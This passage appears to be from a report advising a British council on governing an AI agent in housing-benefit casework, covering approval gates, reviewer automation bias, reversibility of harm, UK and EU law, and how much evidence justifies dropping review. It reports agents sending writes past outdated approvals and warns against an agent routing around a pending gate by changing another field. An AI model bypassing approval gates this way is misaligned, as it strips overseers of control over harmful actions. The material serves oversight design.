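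*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares what happened with what the person approved. In its example, someone approves changing an invoice from "pending" to "paid". The database makes the change and the command reports success, but an automatic rule in the database also creates a notification that nobody approved. Similarly, suspending a housing-benefit claim might trigger an old database rule that also stops the claimant's help with council tax.

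The EffectMatch program holds the change in an open transaction, lists everything that would change, and saves the change only if the list matches the approved result exactly. Each approval can be used only once. If the results differ, the program undoes the change and blocks later steps. If it can't tell whether it has seen every effect, it treats the result as uncertain and also blocks later steps.

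On 206 simulated business tasks with three runs each, EffectMatch saved all 618 correct results. When the researchers left out a necessary write, ordinary execution saved a wrong result in 354 of 618 runs, and EffectMatch saved none. The approved results for these tasks came from earlier correct runs, so EffectMatch had an exact result to compare against. For 12 of the tasks, the researchers worked out the approved result beforehand from the request and the business rules, and EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results. In practice, someone has to specify the approved result for every kind of action. EffectMatch also can't recall a letter or undo a payment in somebody else's system. It can only detect the mismatch afterwards and stop the agent from taking further steps that rely on the wrong result.

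| Design | What the software checks | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Santos-Grueiro | Whether one complete approval covers this action now | Conditions that nobody listed |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Whether the run passed the right gate, and whether the content is unchanged | No test in a live system |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether the result matches the approved one | Effects outside the council's own systems |

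The checks complement each other, but the council should start by binding the approval to the claim and version, because this is fairly simple and prevents the most likely errors. Checking the result is worth adding where one change can trigger others that the reviewer never saw. None of the designs can verify that the reviewer made the right decision.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says its strength varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors in which people follow bad advice from those in which they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. An approval gate can catch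 only the first kind, because the agent sends no request when it wrongly does nothing.

The effect can be large even among specialists. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. 12 of those suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. For very experienced readers, the rate dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

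Other studies found less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker evidence or none. This is encouraging for caseworkers, although radiologists reading mammograms are also experts doing their real work.

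Repeated requests can also cause approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that this is common among users of its programming agent. Users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. Most of the actions were probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

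In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught six that it missed.

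Anthropic had a stake in these figures, which supported its decision to replace most requests with the automatic check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. A check that recognises a destructive command from its text would do worse on a benefit suspension, which may look normal but be wrong because of a phone call nobody recorded. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

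Still, a council can't assume that its gate works. The earlier example assumed a perfect reviewer, so an agent that was 90% sure of a suspension should ask, because the expected loss was 5 units from asking and 50 from acting. If the reviewer approved every correct suspension but caught only 13.6% of the wrong ones, the expected loss from asking would be 5 + 0.1 × 0.864 × 500, or about 48 units. The expected loss from waiting is 45, so the council would do better to leave the claim alone than to rely on that reviewer.

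### Keeping a gate from becoming routine

Approval gates are easier to defend when there are only a few, they cover serious actions, and the reviewers have the means to do the job. Critics can fairly object that a gate everyone approves without checking is worse than none, because it gives the council someone to blame and no real protection. That objection is persuasive against a gate on every action.

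The obvious remedy is to use fewer gates. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. The council could forbid suspensions while an appeal is open, let the agent file notices without approval, and keep the gate for other suspensions.

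But fewer approval requests don't automatically make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group decided on every action. Another saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven that overreached. A third group began by setting rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action.

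| | Every action | Model's selection | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The participants who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the actions they were asked about. Perhaps they felt they had already dealt with the risk when they set the rules. The comparison with the other groups is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, and because they saw only the actions their rules sent to them. People in all three groups said they felt in control, so a council shouldn't judge its gate by asking staff whether they feel in control.

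Reviewing similar requests together can also save effort. A team leader could look at 30 standard letters in one list, with anything unusual at the top. Each letter still needs its own approval for a specific claim and version, and any claim that has changed should drop out of the list. Several actions on the same claim need more care. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models sometimes sent together two writes that a person had approved at version 7. The first write created version 8, which invalidated the second approval. LangChain carried out the second write anyway, while the stricter check refused it. If the actions belong together, the reviewer should approve them as a single change.

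To measure whether reviewers are paying attention, the council can seed the queue with a few proposals it knows are wrong and count how many of them staff reject, as Anthropic did with its testers. Approving a seeded error must never have any effect, so the software should change only what the reviewer sees. Seeded errors may also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare. A small number of them gives only a rough estimate. If a team catches 10 out of 20, its true rate could be from about 27% to 73%. The council should tell staff in advance that it does this, and should use the results to improve requests or reduce workloads before blaming any reviewer.

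Reviewers also need time to check each request. If it takes ten minutes to read the notes and check a payslip, someone with six free hours can handle 36 requests a day. If the agent sends 200, either a backlog will build up or the reviewer will get used to approving requests without checking them. The council can limit the number of open requests and make the agent wait when the queue is full.

Reviewers also need the power to refuse. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a form and a conversation with a manager, the software favours approval regardless of the policy. Reviewers must also be able to check information beyond the agent's evidence, by opening the full record or phoning the claimant. Otherwise they may confirm the agent's mistakes, as investigators sometimes did with an automated system's mistakes in Michigan.

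Reviewers can also decide before they see the agent's recommendation, which *Trusting the Tool* reports reduces over-reliance. The team leader would first see the payment and the notes, choose between filing, asking and suspending, and only then see the agent's choice. This takes longer because the reviewer does the whole task, so it makes sense for suspensions, where an error is serious, but would waste time on standard letters.

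### When nobody answers

If the software takes silence as consent after a day, the gate only notifies the reviewer and delays the action, which then goes ahead unreviewed if the reviewer is ill, on holiday or busy with other cases. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the program that holds the key blocks any action without a matching approval and sends the case back for a decision. Pang and colleagues likewise require that missing information stop the run and never widen what the agent may do.

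Silence isn't a refusal either. The reviewer may never have seen the request, and the action may be necessary. If a payroll notice shows that a claimant's wages have fallen, an unanswered request could leave them short of rent money for weeks. The software therefore needs a plan for each type of action. For a suspension, with invented periods, it might be:

| Time since the request | What the software does |
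| --- | --- |
| At once | Holds the suspension and keeps paying the benefit |
| One working day | Sends the request to a second authorised person |
| Three working days | Alerts the benefits manager |
| Five working days | Cancels the request and gives the case to a caseworker as an ordinary task |

An increase in benefit should move through these steps faster. If the law sets a deadline for a decision, the last step has to come well before it.

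While the request is open, the agent shouldn't try to bypass the gate, for example by changing a different field that also stops the payment. It may take another action that it has separate permission for. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, three models tried to publish code to the live system after someone had withdrawn approval for it. The service blocked them, and in 11 of 12 runs the agents published instead to a test system that their instructions named as an approved alternative. While the suspension is awaiting approval, the council's agent could send the standard letter asking about the payment, if its standing permission covers that.

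If the team leader approves the suspension late, on day six, the software should show that the request has expired, along with the current record. By then the caseworker's note will probably have settled the matter. The council should also count expired requests. If more than a few expire each week, the council has too few reviewers for the agent's workload and should limit the trigger until that changes.

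## Reversibility and harm to the person concerned

Reviewers miss some wrong proposals, and many actions never reach a reviewer. Before letting an agent act, the council therefore has to ask how a mistake would affect the claimant and how much of the harm staff could undo. Restoring the old data may do little for someone who has already missed a rent payment, even though software designers often call an action reversible if they can restore the data.

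### Restoring the record and restoring the person

An action is reversible for a person to the extent that the council can later put them in the position they would have been in without it. By this definition, the three actions in the housing-benefit case rank as follows, from easiest to hardest to reverse:

| Action | Restoring the record | Restoring the claimant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File the notice | Delete the entry | Usually nothing to restore |
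| Send the letter | Mark the letter as withdrawn | A correction clears up the confusion, but can't take back the worry or anything the letter revealed to someone else in the household |
| Suspend the benefit | Change the status and pay what is owed | Depends on how soon it happens |

The suspension in the earlier example stops £640 a month from 10 March. Suppose it was wrong, and staff correct it on one of three dates:

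| Date of correction | What the council can put right | What the claimant has still lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | Everything | Nothing, if nobody has told the landlord |
| 24 March | The missing £640 | A late-payment charge, or interest on a loan |
| 1 September, after an eviction | Six payments, or £3,840 | Their home, and perhaps a child's school place |

In all three cases, the council's accounts end up correct. By September the claimant has received the full £3,840 but has nowhere to live. The council could also pay compensation, but that wouldn't restore a tenancy that someone else now has.

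Reversibility therefore depends on how quickly the council finds its mistakes. If the council usually finds wrong suspensions after three months and landlords start eviction proceedings after two, a suspension is irreversible for some claimants, even if the software can undo it. The council also can't rely on claimants to complain, since nobody had appealed the fraud findings that Michigan reversed in its review.

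### Small changes that are hard to undo

Some changes look minor in the record but are hard to reverse for the person. Suppose closing a review issues a decision, and the claimant has one month to appeal. The agent closes the review on 1 April, the letter goes to an old address, and the claimant learns of the decision on 10 May. A caseworker can set the status back to "open", but this doesn't restore the right to appeal. Someone with the legal power has to extend the deadline or replace the decision. The council should therefore have two commands, one that removes finished work from a task list and one that issues a decision, and give the agent only the first.

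An internal risk flag can also do lasting harm, even if it changes no payment and triggers no letter. Suppose the agent marks the claim "possible undeclared earnings". The fraud team investigates flagged claims first, another team turns down the claimant's request for hardship money because of the flag, and a nightly export copies the flag to a different department. Deleting the original flag doesn't remove the copy or reverse the refusal.

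The council can make flags easier to reverse by giving each one an expiry date and a link to its evidence. Other teams should look up the current flag instead of keeping copies. The software should log each use of a flag so that staff can find the affected decisions when the flag proves wrong, but someone still has to reopen each decision.

### Closing a case because nobody replied

Microsoft's Case Management Agent can close cases on its own. According to Microsoft's *Let it close itself*, once someone has proposed a solution, the agent emails the customer to ask whether it worked and sends reminders. It closes the case if the customer says yes or doesn't reply within a set limit. A reply such as "Still not working" sends the case back for more work. Administrators choose the number and timing of the reminders and can define exceptions. Microsoft scheduled general availability for 31 October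 2025, according to its notice *Automate case lifecycle tasks with Case Management Agent* (2025).

Closing a case when the customer doesn't reply is reasonable for a broken printer, because a customer who still has a problem can write again and loses only a few days. For a benefit claimant, closing the case may end a payment or start an appeal deadline, and the claimant may have an innocent reason for not replying, such as not understanding the language of the email. Microsoft lets administrators choose a single language for all the emails in which the agent proposes solutions, and somebody who can't read the email is unlikely to object. The alternative setting uses the language stored in the case record. It is much safer because, if that language is missing or unsupported, the agent sends nothing and passes the case to a member of staff.

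Closing a case can also affect other customers. In Microsoft's design, it starts a second agent if the case should lead to a knowledge base article. If the solution was wrong and the customer had given up, the wrong answer could end up in an article that staff use for other cases, and reopening the original case wouldn't withdraw the article.

ServiceNow offers a simpler version that uses a timer. By default, it sends a reminder five days after staff resolve a case and closes the case after ten, according to *Automatically close customer service cases*. Administrators can let both the software and staff exclude cases. The council should use such exclusions, in either product, for every case where closing affects a payment, a deadline or a right. It should also count cases closed after no reply separately from confirmed solutions, because otherwise an agent that makes claimants give up will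 look productive. Phoning a sample of the people who never replied would show how many still needed help.

### Ways to limit the harm

The easiest protection is to have the agent prepare a draft. A draft letter changes nothing for the claimant until somebody sends it. However, a draft left in the case record can influence people who read it, especially if it states a guess as fact, and deleting it doesn't change what they now believe. If nobody gets round to sending the draft, the action is missed.

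Delaying a letter is useful when new information is likely to arrive soon. The council could hold each letter until the next afternoon and repeat the state check just before sending it. If the caseworker adds the note about redundancy pay that morning, the check will stop the letter. Holding a letter over a long weekend, when nobody is working on the claim, only makes it arrive later.

The council can also notify the claimant immediately but delay the suspension. It could tell the claimant on 3 March that the payment due on 10 April will stop unless they explain their income. The claimant then has more than five weeks to object and still receives the March payment. If the suspension was right, the council has made one extra payment of £640, which it may be able to recover.

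Compensating actions are a way to deal with work that stops halfway. Garcia-Molina and Salem described the idea in 1987 for long database jobs, which they called sagas. The designer splits the job into steps, each of which the database saves separately, and pairs each step with an action that counteracts it. A suspension might look like this:

```
   step                            compensating action
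1  mark the claim "suspended"      mark it "in payment"
2  cancel the 10 March payment     pay £640
3  write to the claimant           write again with a correction
4  write to the landlord           write again with a correction
```

If the mailing service rejects the letter at step 3, the software pays the £640 and then marks the claim "in payment" again. Otherwise, the claimant's rent money would stop with no explanation. The letter to the landlord comes last because the council can't take it back once the landlord has read it, and the landlord may then decide not to renew the tenancy.

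Compensation has limits even within the record. Between the first step and its reversal, other people and programs can see the claim as "suspended" and may act on it. The claim may also have changed in the meantime. If the claimant has moved out, marking the claim "in payment" would be a new mistake, so each compensating action needs its own state check. A saga only reacts to a step that fails, so if all four steps succeed but the suspension was wrong, the mistake remains until a person finds it. The council can at least store the list of compensating actions with the case, so that a caseworker who upholds a complaint doesn't have to work out what to reverse.

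Caps limit how many people one fault can affect. They have to count people, because a suspension reduces the council's spending and so would not trigger the usual spending cap. Suppose a fault makes the agent suspend the wrong claims, and staff take ten working days to notice. With a cap of 20 suspensions a day, the agent could stop the rent money of 200 households, worth £128,000 a month. A cap of 20 suspensions that no caseworker has yet confirmed would limit the damage to 20 households, however long the fault lasted, provided that caseworkers check properly. Those 20 households would still have their rent money stopped under either cap. Each type of action should also have its own cap, because a run of suspensions could otherwise use up a shared allowance and hold back somebody else's benefit increase.

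Finally, staff need a stop control. It prevents further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones, and stopping at the wrong moment can do harm. If a team leader stops the agent between steps 2 and 3, the payment is gone and nobody has told the claimant. The control should therefore let the software run the compensating actions before shutting the agent down. It should also list everything the agent has done since the fault began and pass waiting cases to staff, because some may involve people who are owed money.

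### When waiting does the harm

Most of these protections slow the agent down, and in some cases the delay causes harm. Suppose a claimant answers the council's letter at 4:50 on a Friday afternoon. She explains the £2,400 and adds that her partner takes her money and has threatened to hurt their child. The council requires a social worker to see any such report within 24 hours. The agent's permission covers only payroll notices, so it puts the email in the queue for Monday. The council misses its safeguarding deadline even though the agent has changed nothing in the record.

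The agent should not handle the matter alone either. A wrong note saying that a parent is dangerous could follow a family for years, and a reply to a shared email address could show the sender's partner what she wrote. The council can prepare a narrower action in advance, in which the agent forwards the original email to the duty social worker, adds no conclusions, contacts nobody in the household, and repeats the alert until a person acknowledges it. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of a social worker's time, which is much less serious than missing a report about a child.

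Continuing to pay the benefit can also harm the claimant. If she does earn £2,400 a month and the council takes six months to decide, she may have to repay £3,840 that she has already spent on rent. A decision to wait therefore needs a person responsible for it as well as a date, but the risk of overpayment doesn't justify suspending the benefit on a guess.

### British rules since February 2026

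Special legal rules apply to decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old rules on such decisions, and the new ones took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

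The rules apply to a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and involves no meaningful human participation. The organisation must tell people about such decisions, let them give their side, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result. Obeying this law doesn't make a suspension reversible, because those safeguards can all come after the decision, and a claimant could lose her home before the council corrects the mistake.

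Stricter rules apply if the decision relies even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health. The council then needs either the claimant's explicit consent, or a legal or contractual basis combined with a substantial public interest. Benefit records often mention illness or disability, so an agent that reads the whole file could bring its decision under the stricter rules without anyone intending it. This is another reason to limit what the agent reads.

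In its March 2026 draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, lists the approval or refusal of housing support as an example of a legal effect. For human involvement to count, a trained person with the authority to change the outcome must consider each decision before it takes effect. Spot checks don't count as involvement in the decisions nobody checked, and neither does designing the system. By this standard, neither a standing permission given beforehand nor a notification afterwards makes a suspension a human decision.

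The guidance wasn't final in mid-November 2026, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its work on automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator was also collecting evidence about AI agents until 20 November to help it write a statutory code (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO's Richard Nevinson has already made its general attitude clear, saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

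### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, is stricter. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A German housing agency that used the same agent would need a law authorising automated suspensions, because there is no contract and consent means little when the alternative is losing the rent money.

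The leading case on what counts as a decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA refused to disclose how it weighted the factors in her score and said its clients made the actual decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders relied on it so strongly that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. It also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

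The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, but the digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would replace the article's prohibition with something weaker. An early draft from the member states left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament did not yet have a position, as Rijo (2026) notes in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The existing article applies until Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

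### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so an agent that can suspend housing support would almost certainly count as high-risk.

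The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026. For the uses on that list, it now applies from 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), says that delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The AI Act classifies whole systems, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies to individual decisions. An agent that can suspend benefits is therefore high-risk even when it is only filing a notice. A separate agent that only files notices might not be high-risk, since the Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. That exemption never covers profiling, which includes evaluating a person's economic situation, so an agent that judges whether £2,400 is a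 regular wage probably wouldn't qualify. Splitting the work between two agents could therefore simplify compliance as well as limit access.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each suspension. It also covers people's ability to reverse the system's output, but reversal may not help a claimant who has already lost a tenancy. The British council isn't subject to the Act, but its supplier may be, because the Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A supplier may well build the same stop control for all its customers.

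The likely position for each action is as follows:

| Law | File the notice | Send the letter | Suspend the benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British rules | Outside, unless others rely on the entry | Outside, unless silence leads to an automatic suspension | Inside, unless a person makes the decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 | As above | As above | Prohibited without a human decision, unless a law authorises it |
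| AI Act, Article 14 | Depends on what else the agent does | Probably inside if the agent evaluates the claimant's finances | Inside from 2 December 2027 |

The letter is a borderline case because its effect depends on who receives it. A claimant with savings may find it a nuisance, while one with a serious mental illness may stop opening their post. If an organisation can't confidently tell who will be significantly affected, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

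### What counts as a decision

Lawyers read the SCHUFA judgment in different ways. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, takes it to mean that work done before the final decision can fall under Article 22, so the credit agency has duties as well as the lender. A 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog finds it less clear that a score is a decision, because the court relied on a factual finding that lenders nearly always followed a poor score. On this narrower reading, a risk flag would be a decision only where staff nearly always act on it.

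The German agency could also argue that its situation is different. The CJEU feared a gap in protection because SCHUFA calculated the score but a lender refused the loan, so the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to. An agency that both flags and suspends can explain the whole process itself. This argument has some force, but the agency would still have to answer the court's other point, that people relied heavily on the score. The judgment doesn't bind British courts, although they may take it into account.

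Draft guidance from the UK's ICO says that software makes no decision of its own if it merely applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. A council might argue that "suspend above £1,500" is such a rule, but so was Robodebt's income averaging, and it would be odd if the law did not cover that. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) adds that automated decisions need not involve complex algorithms, and counts a hospital's use of predicted risk to rank patients as an automated decision if no person is meaningfully involved. It is even harder to argue that an agent that interprets the payment is applying a simple rule, because it evaluates the claimant's circumstances.

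Calling the agent "decision support" doesn't settle whether its flag is a decision either. Inside Privacy reports that many employers described their recruitment software this way, while the ICO's evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement. The council can check its own practice by counting how many flagged claims staff suspend. If they suspend 95 of every 100, the flag resembles SCHUFA's score, and the council should treat it as a decision. If they suspend 30 after reading the notes, the flag looks more like information. No court has said where between those figures a flag becomes a decision.

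## Evidence needed before approval is removed

A high approval rate isn't enough evidence to remove approval. If staff approve 95 of every 100 suspensions the agent proposes, the agent may be good, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the proposals. If the five rejections were right, the expected loss from letting the agent act alone is 25 units per suspension, compared with 5 for asking.

Before the council replaces the approval gate with a standing permission, it needs a record of how often the agent is wrong about that particular action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a separate record of approvals, edits and outcomes for each class of action, and not using evidence from one class to justify another. It deals with programming, but the point applies to letters and suspensions too. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes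 software that treats each class separately. It sorts an agent's actions into 33 classes, 13 of which always need approval, however good the agent's record.

### Four stages

The council can build up the record in stages, each of which exposes claimants to a little more risk than the one before.

| Stage | What the agent does | Main weakness of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | Works through closed cases | The old decisions may be wrong |
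| Shadow runs | Records what it would do on live cases | Nobody sees how claimants would have responded |
| Approved runs | Acts after a reviewer agrees | The reviewer may not have checked |
| Limited autonomy | Acts alone on a few cases, and staff check a sample | Mistakes reach claimants before anyone checks |

In a replay, the software must show the agent the record as it stood when the event arrived. If the agent can see version 18, the caseworker's note reveals the answer. One correct run isn't enough evidence. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) explains that a model's output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because of rounding and the way servers group requests. It therefore counts a test case as passed only if the agent succeeds on all three to five tries, and it reports results for each scenario as well as overall.

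The council should set the pass mark before it sees any results. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) does this and keeps its measures separate so that a good score on one can't hide a bad score on another. *READY or Not* (2026) chooses a threshold for accepting an agent's answers on one set of medical cases, then tests it unchanged on 375 others. Without separate test cases, developers can adjust the agent until it does well on the cases meant to test it.

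Shadow runs test the agent on late notices, duplicates and illegible scans, which a tidy set of closed cases may lack. They also provide the best comparison between the agent and the caseworker, because the caseworker decides without seeing the agent's choice. When the two disagree, a second member of staff should work out which was right. That person should also check some of the cases where the two agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

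Approved runs test the whole process, including whether the letter goes out. The council should count approvals with edits separately from approvals without them. If reviewers correct the same mistake in every letter and then approve the letter, the approval rate is 100%, but an agent acting alone would repeat the mistake every time.

For the last stage, the council might let the agent send ten letters a day about ordinary wages. The evidence has to come from the cases the agent would handle alone, which may be easier or harder than the rest. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method in which experts evaluate the answers that each possible rule would release without review. The method then picks the rule that automates the most work while keeping errors among those answers below a set limit. It also limits the chance of picking a rule that exceeds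 the error limit.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the agent has handled n cases without an error. If its true error rate is e, and the cases are independent and representative of future work, the calculation is:

```
chance of n clean cases   (1 - e)^n
set the chance to 5%      (1 - e)^n = 0.05
95% upper limit on e      1 - 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n
```

An agent with an error rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of handling 300 cases without an error, so 300 clean cases support the claim that its error rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim of "below 0.1%" takes 3,000 clean cases. Taneja and Weber calculate that ten clean approvals, a common rule for dropping review, can't rule out an error rate of 25.9%. They acknowledge that their own software still uses ten by default.

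The expected-cost rule shows how much evidence each of the council's actions needs, assuming as before that asking always gives the right answer.

| Action | Probability needed to act | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean cases needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File the notice | 0.29 | 71% | 3 |
| Send a letter | 0.75 | 25% | 11 |
| Suspend the benefit | 0.99 | 1% | 299 |

The first two numbers are too small to rely on, because three notices could easily come from the same employer on the same day. But they show why one rule shouldn't cover all actions, since ten clean cases are nearly enough to remove approval for a letter but far too few to remove it for a suspension.

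With 300 clean suspensions, the upper limit falls only to the point where acting and asking have the same expected loss. With 3,000, the expected loss from acting would be at most about 0.5 units, a tenth of the loss from asking. Only reviews that lead to a proposed suspension count toward these totals. If the council runs 40 reviews a day and 2% of them lead to a proposed suspension, it will collect 300 in about a year and a half and 3,000 in about 15 years. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that when serious failures are this rare, local experience may never justify wider autonomy for an action, even if every outcome so far has been good. This gives the council a strong reason to require approval for suspensions permanently.

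A good agent can also fail the test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. One error needn't end the trial, but it raises the number of cases needed to support "below 1%" from about 300 to about 475, and a second raises it to about 630. The council can't restart the count after each error and stop once the agent completes 300 cases in a row without one, because an agent that is wrong 1% of the time would reach that target after about 1,900 cases on average, without having improved.

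### When a clean record misleads

The calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed any error. Medical researchers use the same 3/n rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to check first how thoroughly the trial looked for such effects. Reviewers working through an approval queue may not look very thoroughly. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the council's reviewers caught errors at that rate, 300 approvals in a row would be compatible with an error rate of about 7%. The council can plant errors in the queue to estimate the real catch rate, and have a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first decision recheck a sample.

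Some errors also take time to appear. A claimant who gets a wrong letter may not complain for weeks, so the council should wait until the period for a reply or an appeal has passed before it counts a case as error-free.

Rare cases are another problem. The 300 clean cases might include only six with redundancy pay, which would leave an upper limit of 39% on the error rate for that group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers apply the same rule to subgroups such as age bands. The council can replay extra redundancy cases, or limit the standing permission to ordinary wages until it has seen enough redundancy cases. It should also check that the cases are independent. If one employer's payroll run produces 200 identical notices, the agent's success on all 200 is closer to one piece of evidence than to 200.

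Finally, the upper limit no longer applies once the model, the instructions or the council's rule has changed. If the model or instructions have changed, the council can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and have staff examine every difference. If 3,000 representative cases show none, the two versions probably differ in fewer than 0.1% of cases like those. This takes less work than starting again from zero, which would be safe but would never end if repeated after every small edit. The comparison doesn't work for a new rule, because the old answers may now be wrong.

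### Microsoft's two to four weeks

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent looks after systems on the company's cloud. In review mode, the agent proposes a change, such as restarting a service, and waits for an administrator to approve it. In autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft tells customers to start in review mode, observe the agent for two to four weeks, and then use autonomous mode for triggers whose proposals they have consistently approved.

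The switch sensibly applies to particular triggers instead of the whole agent, and Microsoft's advice to keep review for security alerts and for incidents on live systems is also sensible. But elapsed time is a weak measure of evidence. If a trigger leads to three proposals a week, a month without errors gives 12 cases and an upper limit of 22% on the error rate. At the council, four weeks would produce about 16 proposed suspensions, with an upper limit of 17%. A longer period does cover a wider variety of cases, since four weeks in October would miss the annual rent increases in April. The council should therefore set both a minimum number of cases and a minimum period.

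"Consistently approve" also measures reviewers' behaviour, not results. This matters more for a letter whose effects appear weeks later than for a restart, where an administrator can soon see whether the service is healthy again.

The defaults don't match the advice either. New incident plans and scheduled tasks start in autonomous mode, so an administrator who doesn't change the setting skips the observation period. Microsoft's *Run Modes* explains that review mode covers only changes to cloud infrastructure. The agent can send emails and post messages without approval, so a month of review produces no approval record for those actions. Customers who want one have to add separate controls.

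### Results on business tasks

Published tests can help the council decide which models are worth trying, but they can't replace its own record. The test closest to casework is in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). It has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and consulting support, such as updating an insurance claim after collecting the missing details. Software checks the final state of the records and fails the agent for any wrong, missing or extra change. Each model tried each task 20 times.

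| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 20 | Insurance tasks, one try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 47.9% |

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an earlier set of retail tasks on which GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single try but only 25% of the time on all eight tries.

The council's agent gets one try at each real claim, so the single-try rate is the better guide to how many claims it would get wrong. The rate for all 20 tries shows how far to trust one success in a replay. It also shows that Claude Opus 5's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. The model got all 20 tries right on 47.5% of tasks, but it would have done so on only about 0.03% if every try at every task had an independent 66.5% chance of success. A council may therefore be able to find the types of case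 that an agent handles reliably and leave the others to staff.

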